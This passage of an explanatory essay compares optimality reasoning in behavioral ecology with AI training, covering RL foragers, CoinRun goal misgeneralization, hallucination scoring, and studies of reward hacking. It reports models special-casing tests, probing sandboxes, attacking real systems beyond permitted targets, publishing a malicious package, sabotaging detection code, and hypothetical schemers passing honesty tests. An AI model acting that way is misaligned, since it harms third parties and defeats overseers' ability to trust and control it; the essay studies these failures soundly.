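The best-fitting model had separate discount terms for the near and the distant future. But Kane and colleagues inferred the discounting from the behavior they wanted to explain, although for some rats the model also predicted choices in a different task.

The agents' match with the discounted optimum is also imperfect. The average of 0.9 steps hides opposite errors, because the agents stayed significantly too long at 6 and 8 meters and left significantly too early at 12. They responded to distance less than they should have, much as the honeybees varied their loads less than the efficiency model predicted.

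Individual agents also did worse than the average suggests. Wispinski and colleagues' standard error implies that the gap varied by roughly ten steps from agent to agent, and correcting for discounting did not reduce this variation. Each agent made thousands of visits during testing, so chance can't explain much of the variation. By Orzack and Sober's standard, this result supports the claim that training pushed the agents strongly toward the optimum, but not the claim that each agent reached it.

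### Foragers that can predict

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that an agent needs anticipation as well as reward to forage efficiently. They compared DreamerV2, an agent that uses a learned simulation (a world model) to predict the results of its actions, with PPO and R2D2, two agents that learn directly from experience.

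All three foraged in a two-dimensional game with two patches set 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. The reward again shrank by 1% per step. If an agent crosses one square per step, it does best to stay in a patch for about 24 steps when the patches are closest and about 40 when they are farthest apart.

DreamerV2 came near the optimum at all four distances, though it usually stayed slightly too long. PPO stayed far too long at every distance, and on average it stayed longest when the patches were closest, where it should have left soonest. R2D2 didn't learn the task.

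Fonseca and colleagues used the undiscounted optimum, but this makes little difference because the trips are short. DreamerV2's discount of 0.5% per step lengthens the optimal stay by less than two steps, even for the farthest patches.

The reward favored shorter stays, especially where PPO stayed longest, so PPO probably stayed too long because training had not worked well. An observer who didn't know the reward might instead have suspected that something in it made leaving unattractive. In biology, the equivalent would be that conditions had never allowed selection to produce the best behavior. A biologist who makes the phenotypic gambit assumes that this hasn't happened, but an engineer can check by training the agent for longer and seeing whether the stays get shorter.

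The evidence that world models caused the difference is weaker. The three agents differed in many other ways, and Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of them for the task. They trained each type three times but tested only the policy that scored highest in training, so the results reveal little about how much runs varied. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model either, yet they came close to their optimum after 80 times as many training steps. A world model may therefore help an agent learn this task sooner without being necessary.

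### The coin and the end of the level

Both teams tested their foragers in worlds much like the ones used in training. Under those conditions an agent can earn nearly all the available reward while pursuing something other than what is rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. An agent whose goal was the coin would therefore have earned the same score as one whose goal was to run right.

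When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It still avoided the enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, and distinguish it from capability failure, in which an agent in a new situation does nothing sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to illustrate the problem, and distinguishes it from cases where the reward was a poor proxy for what the designers wanted.

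Moving the coin doesn't settle what the agent was after, since it might have been heading for the wall. The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through:

| What the agent pursues | Coin in its usual place | Coin moved | End wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Runs right | Takes the coin | Takes the coin |
| The end wall | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
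| Moving right | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Keeps going |

The agent kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. The network also had a part that estimated future reward, which training used to improve the part that chose actions. Its estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be too simple to say that the agent acquired a single goal.

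Varying the training levels helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the changed levels came to seek the coin, even though it received no information about reward there.

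But no fixed percentage is safe for every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. They call a level distinguishing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly could do badly on it, which here generally means that the cheese is somewhere else. If each level is worth at most one point and 1% of levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average score may therefore leave the mouse with the wrong goal.

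Selection has similarly little reason to correct male dung flies that copulate for too long with virgins, because they seldom meet one.

In practice, the mice kept running to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was about the same in a task with keys and chests, but in a third task 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by giving the agent more practice on levels where its score fell furthest below the best possible one. With this method, 1% was also enough in the mouse task. Most versions of the method still failed when distinguishing levels were extremely rare, because there were few or none to find.

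If no training levels distinguish the intended goal from another, training can't favor the intended one. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) covers two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but require very different behavior elsewhere. It shows that a training method that guarantees only a capable agent with the best behavior in training can produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside it, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

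### Why behavior alone can't reveal a goal

The researchers resolved the ambiguity in CoinRun by running the right tests. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a different ambiguity would remain even if an observer knew what an agent would do in every possible situation. They were writing about machines that infer what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent that may not be perfectly rational.

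Behavior depends on what an agent wants and on how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word planner for whatever turns a goal into a policy, including all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. If R is the goal, written as a reward function, and p is the planner, then the policy is

π = p(R)

The observer knows the agent's policy π and wants to find its reward R. But any policy is compatible with any reward, given the right kind of irrationality, because the agent's planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward is.

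Scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write out the planner and the goal, and found that this doesn't help. Three contrived explanations are about as short as any explanation of the behavior can be:

- The agent has no preferences and follows π automatically.
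- The agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid exactly what it does at each moment, and always fails.

The contrived explanations are short because any planner and goal that produce π already contain all the information needed to write π down, and each explanation adds only a few instructions.

Even the sensible explanation has an alternative of about the same length. An agent whose goal is R and who pursues it well behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is the opposite of R and who always chooses the actions that serve it worst. Length therefore gives an observer no reason to prefer "its goal is to move right, and it is good at that" to "its goal is to avoid moving right, and it is very bad at that".

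The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a strange one in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of human behavior is longer than the contrived ones. As support, they point out that a full description of human biases would need a lot of detail, and that people often disagree about what is rational.

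The theorem is a precise version of Pierce and Ollason's charge that a biologist can always find a function to fit a behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring goals is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them.

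They also considered assuming, much as behavioral ecologists do, that apparent irrationality is the best use of limited thinking power in the environment where people evolved. They thought this assumption would be extremely difficult to apply. It would also require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, and they were certain that this is false.

### What the training reward adds

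A researcher who knows the training reward has much less freedom to explain away a poor fit. Wispinski and colleagues, for example, couldn't have attributed one to their agents' fear of predators, because the simulated world contained no predators and the reward didn't penalize danger.

Knowing the reward also narrows the list of goals the agent might have acquired. If the agent is competent, its goal must be one that earned a high score in training. Reaching the coin and moving right both meet this condition, but staying near the start doesn't.

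But "if it is competent" is an assumption about the planner, of the kind an observer must supply under the theorem. The R in the theorem is the acquired goal, which the training record doesn't contain. The CoinRun agent's goal might be to move right. Its goal might also be to get the coin, but it might be unable to recognize the coin except at the end of a level, which would be closer to a malfunction. More tests could count against particular versions of either explanation, but they could never exclude every combination of goal and error.

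Langosco and colleagues showed how to make the assumption explicit. They assumed that a goal-directed agent is more likely to take a path the better that path serves its goal, and compared this with the assumption that the agent follows fixed responses. In a small grid world, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that reliably walked to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation distinguishes pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, but its reliability depends on its starting assumptions. They add that it quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

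Engineers can also look inside the agent. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, which is much easier to read than most neural networks. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava to avoid was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route for that layout and not the general task, so the researchers could predict that it would fail if the layout changed. The agent did get stuck when they moved the goal and the lava.

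An agent's training history may also be informative. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on another object. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never seen in training, and recorded which one it reached first.

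The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even though nothing in training had rewarded one choice over the other. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second.

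Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the sequence of training goals alone. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training made good predictions for agents with two. This suggests that researchers could estimate in advance what goal a given course of training is likely to instill, much as an ecologist calculates a staying time.

So far the method has worked only in mazes and with one type of network, and each agent came from a single training run, so the details may not carry over to other agents. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to find a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. But the agents that Brown and Young trained usually chose more by shape than by color.

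## Language model errors compared with what was rewarded

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and it usually learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, its developers adjust it to give better answers, often by reinforcement learning. Its errors are harder to explain than a simulated forager's, because the two stages favor different things and developers rarely publish the scores they used. An investigator can still compare the errors with the best-scoring behavior, in four steps:

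1. Write down the score that training actually gave, including the grader's mistakes. A reward for correct answers is in practice a reward for answers that the grader accepts.
2. List the other explanations for the error and what each one predicts.
3. Calculate which behavior would have earned the most reward, given what the model knows and can do.
4. Compare that behavior with the error, in conditions where the explanations predict different things.

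Investigators should calculate what behavior the reward favors before they study the model's errors closely. Otherwise they can easily choose a reward that fits the errors, much as Lewontin accused biologists of choosing functions to fit traits.

### When guessing pays

Language models sometimes give a plausible false answer instead of admitting that they don't know, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

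They argue that such answers persist because the usual scoring favors them. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. That is more than "I don't know" earns, so the best-scoring model always answers.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a model's answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs c points, the expected score for answering is

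p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 3, the model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% confident. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this case, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%.)

The grader's mistakes matter too. If t is the threshold with a perfect grader, and the actual grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers as correct, the threshold falls to (t − f)/(1 − f):

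| Penalty for a wrong answer | Perfect grader | Grader accepts 10% of wrong answers | Grader accepts 50% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always answer | Always answer | Always answer |
| 1 | 50% | 44% | Always answer |
| 3 | 75% | 72% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 89% | 80% |

A developer who set the penalty at 3 but used the worst of these graders would train the model to answer whenever it was more likely right than wrong. Someone who knew only the intended penalty would then mistake the model's guesses for a malfunction.

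Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. This is only indirect evidence about training. Developers want high benchmark scores, so they have a reason to favor models that guess, but they may score answers differently during training.

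### Other reasons for a false answer

Pretraining can produce false answers before anyone rewards the model for answering. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that for such facts, a model whose probabilities match its training text should have an error rate at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Guessing may therefore begin as a byproduct of learning to predict text and survive post-training because the scoring doesn't discourage it.

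These are the main explanations to compare:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The scoring made guessing pay | The model often answers when its confidence is low, and does so less after training with a penalty |
| The model lacks the necessary skill | Errors continue until the model has a better method, even on questions where it is confident |
| The training text contained a false statement | The model tends to repeat the same false answer |
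| Text prediction left the model with a habit | Errors are more common when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text |

A language model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. This is evidence against the error coming from a false statement in the training text, which should have produced the same date each time. We can't tell from the dates whether the guessing came from pretraining or from later scoring.

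In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues derived the last prediction in the table much as an ecologist would. They started from the training task, predicting the next word of internet text, and asked what quirks a system shaped by that task would have. They compared these quirks to back pain and a love of fatty food in people, which also come from a mismatch between past pressures and present use.

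They predicted that the probability of text would affect a model's performance even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. For example, forming an acronym from the first letters of some words should be easier for the model if the letters spell a familiar word than if they spell nonsense, although the procedure is identical. The probability of the words in the question should matter too, but less.

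A model that had learned only to maximize correct answers should treat the two acronyms the same way. Such a test can distinguish between the two objectives, much as measuring honeybees' loads distinguished between maximizing energy gained per second and energy gained per joule spent.

Those predictions predate reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can eliminate some errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so V3 had no easy way to count them. Its error seems to reflect a missing skill rather than a guess encouraged by lenient grading.

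That comparison doesn't test whether R1 is also less sensitive to the probability of its answers. A researcher could test this by giving both models the two kinds of acronym. If the difference in accuracy between familiar words and nonsense were smaller in R1 but still present, next-word prediction would still explain some of its errors, even though later training had rewarded something else.

### Guessing rates in fall 2026

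In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the firm Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Models answer short factual questions without searching the web. The instructions, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell models that it is better to admit they don't know than to answer wrongly, but don't state the size of the penalty.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is a penalty of 1 for each incorrect answer, so a model does best by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

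The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right. A model that always answers and never gives a partially correct answer has a rate of 100%. In fall 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% in November, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

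Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 probably guessed even more. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a main score of 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 69% of the questions it didn't get right.

These models don't always guess, which would be the optimal strategy if wrong answers carried no penalty. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a partial answer or no answer to 41% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. But the instructions favor admitting ignorance, so this result doesn't show that training penalized guessing. A model might have learned to guess by default and to hold back when asked.

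An invented example shows how much the training penalty could matter. Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. It is 95% confident of its answer to 500 of them, 60% confident on 200 and 10% confident on 300, and these confidence levels are accurate. Suppose also that it follows the threshold it learned in training, whatever the benchmark's instructions, and never gives partial answers:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Hallucination rate |
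|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 625 | 375 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 595 | 105 | 300 | 26% |
| 3 | 475 | 25 | 500 | 5% |

The model has the same factual knowledge in every row and uses it optimally for its training reward. Differences in training rewards alone could therefore produce a spread as wide as the one Artificial Analysis found. But the spread could be just as wide if developers had all used the same penalty and some models were worse at estimating whether their answers were correct. A developer would change the scoring in the first case and improve the model's estimates in the second. Developers haven't disclosed the training rewards, so we can't tell from the published rates which change is needed.

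The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 600 correct answers, 100 wrong ones and 300 not attempted has a rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 200 of the questions it had declined, its rate doubles to 50%, although it makes no more mistakes. Some of the spread may therefore reflect how much the models know. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, after Claude Fable 5.2.

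Which model scores higher also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher when there is no penalty, but Carbon overtakes it if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

Benchmark scoring has also changed since Kalai and his colleagues criticized it. Artificial Analysis says its overall index, which combines nine benchmarks, gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. In the invented example, the model that always guesses would get 6.3 of these 15 points, while the models with 50% and 75% thresholds would get 9.7 and 9.5. A developer training a model for this part of the index would have no reason to make it guess every time.

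Outsiders can learn something about a model's threshold by varying the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question and checking whether models answer less often as it rises. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. With no stated threshold, Gemma usually declined to answer only when its confidence fell below 38.6%. That policy would be best if a wrong answer lost about 0.63 points.

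When the researchers did state a threshold, Gemma adjusted its behavior but gave too little weight to its own confidence. The experiment shows that both the instructions and Gemma's confidence affect whether it answers. But it can't show what penalty Gemma's developers used for errors, because an overconfident model that had learned to avoid errors might behave the same way as a well-calibrated model that had learned to tolerate them.

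### Tasks that only an exploit can complete

A model that passes an ordinary programming task's tests may have solved the problem or found a flaw in the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity by altering programming tasks so that no honest solution can pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that adds two numbers, while one test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A model could pass by writing a special case for that test but not by following the instructions, so lack of skill can't explain a pass, although it can explain a failure.

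*ImpossibleBench* reports that leading models often cheated in this way and that stronger models generally did so more. This fits misaligned optimization better than malfunction. But the pass rate depends on a model's skill at cheating as well as its willingness to cheat. Suppose two models each try to cheat half the time. If one succeeds in 40% of its attempts and the other in 90%, their pass rates will be 20% and 45%.

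A model might also pass the tests because it treats them as better evidence of what the user wants than the instructions. That explanation would be less plausible if the model were explicitly told to report any contradiction between the two.

Anthropic used a similar design in September 2026 to test its Claude models. In one set of simulated tasks, a model could succeed only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. In another, it took part in a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The results were as follows, with the models in the order in which Anthropic lists them:

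| Model | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox | Hacking runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 21% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% | 22% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% | 39% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 82% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% | 12% |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 33% |

The most recent models tried to leave the sandbox least often, so more capable models don't always cheat more. The models also rank differently in the two columns. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. A single rate of cheating for each model would therefore be misleading. Anthropic warns that the rates in the hacking exercise are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior.

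These scenarios measure what models do after training. Anthropic also looked for related behavior during training, where it would have affected the reward. A classifier searched for episodes in which a model recognized a rule, argued its way around it and then broke it. It flagged 1.7% to 4.1% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training.

Mythos 5 most often argued that the tests wouldn't check for the violation, an argument that appeared in 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly 1% of all episodes. In one episode, the model recognized that restarting a program was technically against the instructions but reasoned that only the final state of the files would affect its grade. The best-scoring behavior in that episode depends on what the grader checked, not on the instructions.

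### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Anthropic ran those simulations because Claude models had broken into real computer systems in four incidents. Each began as an exercise in which a model had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognized that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by mistake and repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but the command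 for doing so didn't work, and the model eventually broke into other systems.

Anthropic had described the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. On that account, the incidents were malfunctions caused by a lack of information, and evidence that a target was real should have stopped the models.

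Anthropic tested this by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in 88% when Anthropic added extra signs of a real network. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, with or without the extra signs. A direct statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

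Mythos 5 could also recognize the evidence. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic therefore concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly.

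Opus 4.7 responded differently. It already recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it:

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A direct message prohibiting access | 0% |

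The model seems to have been mistaken mainly about whether it had permission. That is easier to fix than Mythos 5's disregard of ordinary evidence, but Anthropic still judged the behavior reckless because the model hardly ever checked.

The reruns also suggest a simpler influence on all three models, a tendency to continue what they are already doing. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it received, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the next action.

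To see whether the training rewards could have predicted any of this, suppose that completing a task earns one point and giving up earns nothing. A model that can't complete the task honestly has a chance q of completing it by breaking a rule. If the grader notices the violation with probability d and then subtracts k points, breaking the rule pays whenever

q > dk

If the grader checks only the final result, d is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Giving up plays the same role in this calculation as "I don't know" does in the guessing model. If giving up earned 0.4 points, a model with a 30% chance of success would score higher on average by giving up, even if nobody ever noticed violations.

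The calculation predicts most rule-breaking when a task has no permitted solution and stopping earns nothing. Some of Mythos 5's training fits this prediction. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and excused it on the grounds that the websites or applications were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model made up data, guessed passwords and bypassed warnings while trying to finish.

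If the reward had consistently favored arguing around rules, models should have done it more often as training went on. In Mythos 5, the rate instead fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late. It also fell in one of the other four models and stayed about the same in the other three. Anthropic took this as evidence that its training tasks don't directly encourage such reasoning, but it found no definitive root cause.

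The evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier could detect the reasoning only when a model wrote it down. If a model learned to break rules without mentioning them, the measured rate would fall while the behavior continued. A better test would be to count the violations themselves and how often they raised the score.

Rewards also can't distinguish between policies that behave the same way in training. The websites and applications in those flawed computer tasks were simulated, so a model that took destructive actions only in simulations would have earned the same score there as one that took them anywhere. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's training reward couldn't distinguish between seeking the coin and going to the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end.

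Anthropic could therefore have predicted from the rewards that a model might persist by forbidden means when it had no permitted way to succeed, but not whether it would do so on the real internet. The rewards also don't yet explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the other models. The calculation would still have been useful, because it identifies the conditions that most need testing. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

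Anthropic could apply the calculation to its other models. Its training records should show, for each model and type of task, how many episodes rewarded breaking a rule more than stopping. If reward explains the differences between models, the models with the most such episodes should also break the most rules in new tasks that have no permitted solution.

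## What a match with the reward leaves undecided

Suppose Anthropic made that check and found that the models that broke the most rules had been rewarded for it most often in training. The result would suggest where the behavior came from, but not what the models were pursuing. Behavioral ecologists can often leave that question about animals open. A hummingbird that stays at each flower for the best length of time may just leave whenever the nectar slows to a certain rate. The optimality model is right about selection whether or not the bird has any notion of energy per second. AI developers have more reason to answer the question, because they will use the system in situations unlike its training, where different goals will lead to different behavior.

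### Different goals with the same training record

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris analyzed this problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat a trained system as a collection of computations that influence its actions. Training strengthens a computation when the actions it favors earn reward. To predict which computations are most likely to survive training, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of the causes and effects of reward, then work out how well a system would score if it pursued each item.

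Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high grade from another AI model. Suppose some of the tests are wrong. The agent earns the most if it writes good programs, adds special cases to pass the wrong tests, and tells the grader whatever the grader likes. Very different systems would do all of this:

- A reward seeker wants a high score for its own sake.
- A schemer has some long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and earns reward so that its goal survives training and its developers release it.
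- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives and habits, such as making tests pass or agreeing with the reader, which together happen to earn the most reward.

The match with the reward is still evidence against the goal of doing only what the developers intended, because an agent with that goal would let the incorrect tests fail and earn less reward. The special cases don't rule that goal out, since training may have changed the agent's beliefs instead. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that the agent might have come to think its developers want the special cases. If so, it would stop once they convinced it otherwise, whereas a reward seeker would continue for as long as the special cases earned reward.

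Developers can also run what the two researchers call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The systems should respond differently:

| System | Response to the offer | Likely behavior after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | Accepts | Keeps trying to score well |
| Schemer | Refuses, so that developers will release it | Seeks power when it has a good opportunity |
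| Kludge | Depends on its habits | Depends on its habits, and may resemble its behavior in training |
| System with the intended goal | Refuses | Does what its developers want |

The test can expose a reward seeker, but a competent schemer passes it as easily as a system with the intended goal. Developers who repeatedly discard systems that fail may therefore select for schemers. A schemer has to consider its own training. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported in October 2026 that one language model sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape later models.

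The reward can't rank these systems, so any ranking has to rest on other considerations, which conflict. Almost any long-term goal could produce a schemer, so there are many more possible schemers than reward seekers. But habits take less computation than working out what will earn reward or how reward serves a distant goal. Training may also never reach the best-scoring behavior. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without learning certain high-reward hacks because they never happened to try them, much as selection can't spread a mutation that never occurs.

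The model also leaves out influences such as a system's own reflection. Mallen wrote in a May 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that reflection might turn out to be the main influence on a system's goals. If so, selection on behavior in training would be a poor guide to what the system ends up pursuing.

### Whether training produces reward seekers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that training is unlikely to produce reward seekers. Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. An agent can earn a lot of reward without meeting this definition.

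Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to put the trash away, and those are mostly about trash. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has little reason to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of clearing up trash.

Turner also rejected the argument that selecting for reward must produce systems that pursue reward. Evolution selected for fitness without producing animals that aim at it. The great tits at the conveyor belt, for example, were after mealworms. And if an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favors pursuing red objects and pursuing reward equally.

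This last point is sound, but it doesn't favor the red object either. The goal an agent acquires depends on what it is already computing when the reward arrives. Unlike Turner's robot, language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so there may be thoughts about reward to strengthen from the start. Turner wrote in the essay that he had not yet analyzed this case, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from experience.

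The variety of the training tasks matters too. A habit that suits one task may be useless in the next, while an agent that can work out how it will be scored does well on a new task immediately. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore expect varied training to favor general motives such as reward seeking. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, a few narrow motives could be enough to score well.

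Reward hacking is weak evidence that language models pursue reward, though some critics of Turner treat it as proof. An agent that adds a special case for a wrong test may care only about passing tests. Yudelson and Ivanov reported more relevant evidence in June 2026, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that could be hacked for reward. Both models went on to hack new tasks with a different structure, and both sought reward more often than before training. Training can therefore strengthen reward seeking, although a higher rate doesn't mean reward is a model's main goal.

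### Misconduct that training never rewarded

Researchers can learn more about what a system has acquired by changing its training and observing what else changes. Anthropic researchers did this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. They first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training where they knew cheating was possible. One way to cheat was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests ran.

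The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in ways that had never earned reward. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims and reasoned about hiding its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers used inoculation prompting, adding a line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

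Calculating the reward-optimal behavior would give the same answer for both versions, because the tasks and scoring were the same. The models also behaved almost identically on those tasks, so the difference in their other misconduct must have come from what the cheating meant in each version. The model trained without the extra line was learning to do something it had reason to think was wrong, whereas the line made cheating something the instructions allowed.

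Other researchers have since reproduced parts of this result. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used open models and tools, since outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's. The most serious misconduct came from models that had learned about cheating from their instructions, but some models that had learned about it from documents misbehaved more often overall. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misconduct rose when models began to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to. Models whose instructions presented cheating as acceptable showed about as much misconduct as models that had never cheated.

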